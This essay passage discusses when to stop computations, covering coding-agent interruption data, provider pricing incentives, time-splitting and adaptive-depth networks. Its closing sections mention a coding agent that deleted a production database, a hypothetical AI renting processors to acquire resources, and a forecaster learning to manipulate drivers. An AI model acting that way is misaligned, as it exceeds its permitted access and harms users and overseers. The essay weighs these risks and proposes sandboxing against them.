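Checking on a program takes attention. In the earlier example, an answer worth 1 appears after one minute or ten, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.05. Stopping at the best fixed time yields 0.50 on average, and stopping at a notification that takes no attention yields 0.725. If there is no notification and the user checks every minute, with each check subtracting 0.02, an early answer yields 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93 and a late one yields 1 − 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, an average of 0.615. If each check subtracts more than 0.041, as much as about 49 seconds of waiting, the user does better to set a timer for ten minutes and not check before then.

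A user with a performance profile can check far less often. If the user knows that the answer comes after either one minute or ten, they need to check only once, after the first minute, and they average 0.705.

The interviews suggest that real waits are hard to plan around. One participant said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they meant to. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research that puts programmers' recovery from an on-screen interruption at 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. In the example, checking beats the timer by at most the equivalent of 4.5 minutes of waiting. A programmer who loses ten minutes of other work with each check would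 therefore do better not to check at all.

Better displays don't remove this burden. Pu and colleagues built a side panel that points out decisions the agent has made and suggests directions to explore. The 16 people who tried it switched away less and felt more involved, but their mental workload rose, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Agents had reduced the workload of 83% of them, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

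### How people stop running agents

Coding agents provide the largest records of people stopping computations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its agent Claude Code interrupt about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code turns in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to make public.

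These rates are low partly because most turns end before a user could decide whether to stop them. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and 20 seconds in *SWE-chat*. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If interruptions were independent, new users would interrupt at least once in about a fifth of such sessions, and experienced users in nearly a third.

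Most of these interruptions are attempts to redirect the agent rather than judgements that the answer is good enough. The developers in the survey said they stepped in mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Users also criticise finished work far more often than they interrupt work in progress. In *SWE-chat*, they corrected or rejected the agent's output, or reported a failure, after about 46% of prompts. This suits contract algorithms and short time limits, which give the user a finished result to judge before the next run.

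Two findings hint that some users give up too early. *SWE-chat* examined the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was users ending the session before the agent had produced anything useful. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions, novices abandoned 19% of their sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Neither finding proves that users were wrong to stop when they did. A session cut off early will get a low rating even if the user stopped because the task no longer mattered. A novice who gives up may be right that more time wouldn't help. Language models also rated both expertise and success by reading transcripts, so the two measurements aren't independent. To show that a stop came too early, researchers would have to let a copy of the run continue and see what it produced.

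### Settings that nobody changes

Users who can set a time limit may never do so, an objection that Branwen takes from Jeff Dean. In *Systems and Machine Learning*, Dean (2022) lists five examples of settings "usually not changed from their defaults", including the number of threads and the size of a cache. He gives no data, but the claim is easy to believe for settings like these, because hardly any user has a reason to prefer 16 threads to 12.

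A time limit is different, since the right value depends on how urgent the user's problem is. Dean's own conditions for success support this, because programs that learn their settings need a numeric measure to optimise. For running time, that measure has to include how much delay matters, which again depends on the user.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary users neglect such choices. Until OpenAI introduced automatic selection in August 2025, ChatGPT users had to pick a reasoning model from a menu. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, then reported that the share of people using reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, took this as a sign of how few people had used the menu. But the figures are daily, so they leave out most people who chose a reasoning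 model only once a week for a hard question.

Developers say they behave differently. In the survey, 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and 27% said they usually kept the default. These developers use agents a lot and notice the cost (only 9% said that cost and usage limits didn't affect them). People seem to change a setting when they can see how it affects them.

When users keep the default time limit, it hurts urgent users more than patient ones. For the program whose quality after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t), a default of 2.3 minutes is ideal for someone who loses 0.1 per minute. A patient user who loses only 0.02 per minute gets a utility of 0.85 out of a possible 0.90. An urgent user who loses 0.4 per minute could have had 0.23 by stopping after 55 seconds, but ends up at −0.02, slightly worse off than without the program. If the program can resume from where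 it stopped, a default for unknown users should therefore be on the short side, because patient users can ask for more time but urgent users can't get time back.

### Handing the decision to a monitor

A user can avoid both watching and guessing by giving a monitor a deadline, a target quality or the rate at which delay reduces the result's value. In Grass and Zilberstein's system, users choose a monitor from a library. One monitor applies the user's utility function once to fix the running time. Another applies it again at each stage, using new information about the results and the surroundings.

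A user's errors have different effects under the three kinds of instruction. The firm described earlier has equal numbers of fast and slow problems and loses 0.1 for each minute of computing. The table gives its average utility when the user picks the best value and when the user is off by a factor of two. For the target quality, the factor applies to the distance from a perfect score, so a target of 0.89 becomes 0.78 or 0.94.

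| Instruction | Best value | Too low by a factor of two | Too high by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit (1.86 minutes) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Target quality (0.89) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Price of time (0.1 per minute) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Users don't need to know precisely what a minute is worth to them, since one who misjudges it by a factor of two still does better than one who sets the perfect time limit. But the last row assumes a monitor that can tell a fast problem from a slow one as it runs, and that stops each at the right moment for the value the user gave. A time limit needs only a clock, while a target quality needs a program that can measure the quality of its results as it runs, and a backup time limit because some problems may never reach the target.

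A user who states how much each extra second of waiting matters to them has still made the stopping decision, and the monitor only calculates when to stop. Similarly, an investor who tells a broker to sell if a share falls to €50 has decided to sell at €50, even though the broker acts at a moment the investor didn't pick.

The other view is that the instruction leaves too much undecided. A broker can read the share price off a screen, but a monitor has to forecast how much an answer will improve, using a profile that someone else compiled and a quality measure that someone else chose. In the mine test described earlier, two far-sighted monitors with the same utility function scored 56 and 88, so a user who gave both the same instruction would have got very different results. The user also gives the instruction before seeing any answers, and might want something different after seeing one.

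Whether the broker comparison fits a monitor depends on three things. The first is who sets the rule. In Horvitz's intensive-care system, the stopping decision belongs to the physician who stated in advance how much harm delay would do, not to the doctor at the bedside. This may be a good arrangement, but it does not give the user control.

It also matters whether the user can inspect the stopping rule. Anyone can check a rule such as "stop at quality 0.9, or after four minutes" against a log of the run. But if a model has learned when to end its own reasoning, as with Settle, nobody can read its rule, and the user can only compare when it stopped with the results.

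Finally, the user has to be able to override the stopping rule in time, either to stop a run early or to continue it past the point where the rule would stop it. Stopping early is easy, but the user can continue a stopped run only if it can be resumed, so a monitor should suspend runs rather than abandon them. If a program finishes within a second, the user can't override the rule in time and can control when it stops only by setting a sensible rule beforehand.

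A monitor can also prompt the user before it goes past a limit. Among the surveyed developers who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. But people can be slow to reply. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, measured how long coding agents wait for the user's next message. About one wait in five with Claude, and nearly one in three with OpenAI's Codex, lasted more than five minutes. A program that stops to ask should therefore have instructions in case nobody answers.

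People who are given a decision don't always make it carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. A monitor that applies a rule the user thought about once may reflect the user's wishes better than many prompts that the user dismisses.

### When the provider sets the default

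Companies that run language models usually charge for each token, including reasoning tokens that the user never sees. They can also set how much a model reasons by default. Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, show why this is a problem. In their example, a provider can answer questions with little computation or a lot, and charges 25% more than its costs. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

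| | Little computation | A lot of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Value to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| User's gain | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |

The provider makes four times as much profit from the longer computation, and the user loses about half the benefit. Competition doesn't help, because the only rival offers the user at most $0.38. In experiments with open-weight models, Velasco and colleagues estimated that a market of this kind can be up to 19% inefficient. This model describes providers' incentives and isn't evidence that any provider acts on them.

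Their remedy is an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality for each task. In the example, letting the user choose the amount of computation would also work, and it is simpler. The user would pick the short run and gain $0.54. So the argument for leaving the running time with the user only requires here that the user wants a good result at a low price, not that the user is a better judge than the provider.

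A provider that charges a flat monthly fee can instead have an incentive to shorten the model's reasoning, because shorter reasoning saves it money and the subscriber pays the same. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* notes that OpenAI saves money when its automatic model selection sends users to smaller models, although the selection also gave many free users their first access to reasoning.

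A change to Claude Code shows how much a default can matter. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the interface look frozen to some users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic later named this change as one of three causes of a drop in quality. Anthropic had resolved all three by April 20. Its stated reason for the change was delay, not cost. A poor display was part of the problem, and users might have been willing to wait if they could see that the model was making progress.

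According to Fortune (2026), Claude Code users could undo the change by setting the effort level themselves, but Pro subscribers who used the desktop version or Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not. The provider now made the stopping decision for these subscribers, regardless of how much they valued their time.

Users who pay by the token can limit their spending by capping each request, but they depend on the provider to count the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that a provider's revenue rises in proportion to the number of tokens it reports, which gives it a reason to report too many. Users also need a performance profile to choose a sensible cap. Providers have by far the most data for this, but a provider that profits from long runs has little reason to publish a profile that shows where the improvement ends.

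## Which choices about computation stay inside the tool?

A user who gives a program ten seconds, or a model 8,000 tokens, sets only the total amount of computation. The program still has to choose what to compute next, which method to use and how to divide that amount among its parts. Designers can make some of these choices before the run. Others depend on results that appear during the run, so neither a designer nor a user who can only stop the run can make them.

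### Dividing the time before the run

Zilberstein's automated repair system has to divide its time between diagnosis and treatment. If the user allows t seconds and diagnosis gets x of them, the best x is the one that maximises

U*(q₁(x), q₂(t − x))

where q₁ and q₂ are the performance profiles of the two stages, and U* is the worth of a repair based on a diagnosis and a treatment plan of those qualities. With the profiles of the earlier example, U* is (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−(t−x)/2)). At the best split, an extra instant adds as much to one stage as to the other, so e^(−x) = ½e^(−(t−x)/2). Solving for x gives (2 ln 2 + t)/3, the 0.46 + t/3 of the earlier example. With that split, the combined quality is about 2 − 1.89e^(−t/3) for any total above 0.7 seconds. The user can therefore treat the two stages as a single contract algorithm with a single profile.

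The table shows what other splits of ten seconds achieve.

| Diagnosis (seconds) | Treatment (seconds) | Combined quality | Time the best split needs for the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 6.2 | 1.93 | 10.0 seconds |
| 5 | 5 | 1.91 | 9.2 seconds |
| 1 | 9 | 1.62 | 4.8 seconds |
| 9 | 1 | 1.39 | 3.4 seconds |

The designer doesn't need very precise profiles, because an even split wastes less than a second. But a lopsided split wastes more than half the time, and the user can't make up for that by choosing when to stop.

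Designers can do this calculation before anyone uses the system. They work out the best split for every total and store it in a table with the combined profile, a step Zilberstein calls compilation. During the run, the program only looks up the row for the user's total. Results from the run don't affect the split, so anyone can check the table beforehand to see how the program will divide its time.

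Compilation gets harder as the number of stages grows. There are about 4 trillion ways to divide 100 units of time among ten stages, and Zilberstein's 1996 article notes that the general problem is NP-complete. For example, if each stage produces nothing until it has run for a fixed time, choosing which stages to run is like packing a knapsack with items of different weights and values, where half an item is worthless. In a related task, a planner shares its time among unfinished plans that expire at different moments. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, use the knapsack problem to prove that this task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. But if the planner knows when each plan expires, and every extra second on a plan helps less than the one before, an efficient method finds the best schedule.

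A shortcut called local compilation merges two stages into one compiled profile, then merges that profile with the next stage, and so on. For ten stages in a row, it takes about 46,000 comparisons instead of 4 trillion. Russell and Zilberstein proved that the result is still optimal if a better input never makes a stage's output worse and each stage passes its result to only one other stage. The designer can then find the best result the early stages can produce in each amount of time without considering the later stages. This no longer works if, for example, the treatment planner and a cost estimator both use the diagnosis. They could need different diagnosis times, but the diagnosis runs only once and has to suit both.

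Designers can also choose methods in advance. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems in its first minute and none after that, method B solves 50% in nine minutes and 55% in ten, and the two methods fail independently. With ten minutes, A alone solves 60% and B alone 55%, but running A for one minute and then B for nine solves 80%.

### When the next step depends on the last result

A schedule fixed in advance doesn't adjust to what the program learns as it runs, but this may make very little difference. Shperberg and colleagues give an example in which a planner has three unfinished plans and can work on only one at a time. Plan A takes two minutes, or one minute in a tenth of cases, and is usable half the time. Plan B takes two minutes and is also usable half the time. Plan C takes three minutes and is usable 60% of the time. Plan A expires after two minutes, and the others expire after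 four. The best fixed schedule, A and then B, finds a usable plan 75% of the time. A planner that starts with A and switches to C instead of B when A fails after one minute succeeds 75.5% of the time.

Results along the way matter much more in games. Suppose a program has ten possible moves and time for 1,000 simulated games. Eight of the moves lose nearly every game, and the other two win 55% and 50% of the time. If the program simulates each move 100 times, it picks the better of the two good moves about 76% of the time. If it simulates each move 20 times, drops the eight bad ones and divides the remaining 800 games between the other two, it picks the better one about 93% of the time. Simulating all ten moves equally would take 4,200 games to do as well. The program couldn't make this choice from a table prepared beforehand, because nobody knows which moves are bad until the simulations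 have been run.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned this idea into a general rule. They treat each search step as a decision, and value it by how much it can be expected to improve the move that the program finally makes. If the best move so far has an estimated value of α, a step that examines some other move is worth

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, over all x greater than α

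where p(x) is the probability density of the other move's estimated value after the step. Suppose α is 0.6. Another move has a value of 0.5, and a closer look will change this to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance. Half the time the look improves the choice by 0.1, so it is worth 0.05. If a closer look could raise the value to 0.55 at most, it would be worth nothing, however uncertain the program is about that move. The program always takes the step with the highest value after subtracting the cost of its time, and it stops when no step is worth its cost.

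Russell and Wefald tested their program on the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which examines every line of play to the same depth except those that can't affect the choice. Both programs evaluated positions the same way. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) gives results for a refined version. Against an alpha-beta search two moves deep, it won eight of 16 games while examining about a fifth as many positions. Against a search six moves deep, it won six of eight games and examined 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4.64 million. Eight games is a small sample, and the position counts leave out the time the program spent deciding which positions to examine, so it saved less time than the factor of 60 suggests.

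Monte Carlo tree search evaluates moves by simulating games from them. UCT, its best-known rule for choosing the next simulation, scores each move as its average result plus a bonus of √(κ ln N / (2n)). Here N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that began with this move, and κ sets the size of the bonus. With κ = 1 and 1,000 simulations, a move that has won half of 100 games scores 0.69, and a move that has won four games out of ten scores 0.99, so the program next tries the move with fewer simulated games.

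Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, argue that this rule was designed for a different problem, choosing among slot machines, where every trial on a bad machine loses money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so a program can run more simulations of moves that look poor. They replaced UCT's choice of first move in each simulation with an estimate of the value of computation. They also let the program stop early when more simulations had little value and save the unused ones for later moves. On a small Go board, with a basic allowance of 10,000 simulations per move for each player, their program won 64% of its games against UCT. UCT already concentrates on promising moves, so the advantage would probably be larger over a program that divides its simulations evenly among moves.

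Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that a program that skips this calculation and always takes the most informative step can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose a delivery program gives even odds that a customer is home, and a wrong guess costs €1. It also assumes that a bridge is open, but 10% of the time the bridge is closed and the mistake costs €100. Checking on the customer provides about twice as much information as checking the bridge, but it saves only €0.50 on average, compared with €10 for the bridge.

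### Neural networks that vary their own depth

A neural network can also spend more steps on some inputs than on others. In Graves's *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), the network produces a probability of stopping after each step and stops when these probabilities add up to nearly 1. Training penalises computing time, so the network learns to continue only when the improvement in its output outweighs the penalty. The designer sets the size of the penalty by hand, and Graves notes that the network's behaviour is quite sensitive to it.

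More recent work applies the idea to looped language models, which run each token through the same block of layers several times. Tokens seem to differ in how many loops they need. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes a 24-loop model in which about half of the predictions had stopped changing by loop 16, while 19% changed at the last loop.

Stopping at different depths can save a lot of computation when some problems are clearly harder than others. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. When every problem got the same number of loops, their best model needed 3.5 loops to reach 98% accuracy. When the program stopped each problem as soon as the model was confident enough, it needed only 1.5 loops on average. This confidence rule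 did better than stopping mechanisms that the network learned, so designers can get much of the benefit from a rule that people can read. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in loops. In one test, cutting the average from 6 loops to 1.26 made the program only 1.36 times as fast, because it also spent time on work outside the loops.

On ordinary text, the gain is much smaller. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) measured it at exactly equal computation in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* Their model set the number of loops for each token, up to eight, and averaged about three. Randomly reassigning the same loop counts among the tokens raised its prediction error from 1.220 to 1.229 bits per byte of text. That increase is about 3% of the gap of 0.24 bits per byte between their smallest model and their largest, which has about nine times as many parameters.

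The gain is small partly because extra loops hardly help these models. A model trained to run three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to run eight, so moving loops from easy tokens to hard ones can't help much. Serving many users at once reduces the benefit further. A server that generates 32 texts together has to wait at each step for the token that needs the most loops. In one model that Wu, Heo and Tan tested, tokens stopped after 2.8 loops on average, but the server ran 4.4. Measured by the loops the server ran, the model was barely better than one that ran the same number of loops for every token.

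### Is choosing computations a form of agency?

Russell's Othello program compares possible steps and takes the one with the highest expected utility, which is how many textbooks describe a rational agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen counts such choices, or "actions internal to a computation", as a kind of agency. In Branwen's view, there is no sharp boundary between a program and its environment, only a series of layers, and the more layers a program controls, the more it can do.

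Branwen also warns that a highly capable tool will contain its own planners, which might discover dangerous strategies while working out how to plan, and then carry them out. This seemed mostly theoretical to Branwen until GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents.

Tuisov's definitions support the opposite answer. In his model, a step of computation can affect only the final answer and the cost of reaching it. He excludes programs whose intermediate steps change the outside world, because those steps have good or bad effects of their own. *Learning to select computations* (2017) also uses the condition that computations have no external effects. On this view, a program that chooses which Othello position to examine next is making a decision, but that decision affects no one until the program makes its move.

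This is the better answer for the Othello program, the compiled repair system and the looped models, which can affect the world only through their outputs. It fits less well when a step of computation can itself affect things outside the program. If an AI can rent processors, the same calculation that picks the next position to examine may show that renting more of them is worth the price. Critics of agent AI worry about systems that acquire resources, and this one would do so just because it was trying to give a good answer.

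How designers measure success also matters. If training rewards a traffic program whenever its forecasts come true, the program may learn to favour forecasts that drivers make true by reacting to them. It would then benefit from computing how to influence drivers, even though all of that computation stays inside the program. The training that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI avoids this because it never rewards predictions for their effects.

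Even without agency, a program that is good at choosing computations is more capable within any given limit. In the example with ten moves, it achieved with 1,000 simulations what would have taken 4,200 if they were spread evenly across the moves. Someone who relies on a limit of 1,000 simulations to keep a program weak will overestimate how much the limit weakens it.

### What a time limit guarantees

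An outside limit guarantees that the run ends on time and caps its computing cost at a known amount. If a program uses 16 processors at €0.05 a minute each, a ten-minute run costs at most €8, whatever the program does with the time. The guarantee holds only if something outside the program enforces the limit, and if the limit covers any other programs or processors the program brings in.

Even a perfect stopping rule inside the program may not limit how long it runs. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between a move that wins half its games and one that is equally likely to win a third or two thirds of them. If simulations are quick enough, the best rule is to simulate the uncertain move until its wins and losses differ by two. Wins and losses can keep cancelling out, so no fixed number of simulations is always enough. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number has an upper limit,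 but only a stop from outside the program rules out a rare, very long run.

A program searches ten times as much in the same number of seconds on a machine ten times as fast, so it would be unwise to rely on a short time limit to stop it from finding a dangerous plan.

An answer produced under a time limit can still be harmful, and stopping early can make it more dangerous. Suppose a program proposes a drug dose and then checks it against the patient's other medicines. A user who stops the program before the check gets an unchecked dose, unless the designers made the program withhold it. Someone reviewing the answer may also miss the problem. Branwen cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary may leave out the most important drawback of its suggestion, and adds that people check less as they come to trust a tool.

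A time limit also doesn't prevent harmful actions before the stop. The coding agent that deleted a production database did so in about nine seconds, so a one-minute limit would not have prevented the deletion.

Preventing such actions requires restricting what each step can change. Tuisov's condition could serve as a practical rule that the program may change nothing except its own memory and the computing bill until it returns its answer. Designers can enforce this by giving the program a copy of the data, no network connection and no way to rent other machines. A route planner can work well under this rule, and a coding agent can run its tests on a copy of the project. An agent that books hotels has to act to do its job, so it needs other restrictions, such as a spending limit. A time limit would cap its computing costs, but the agent could still book an expensive room within a few seconds.
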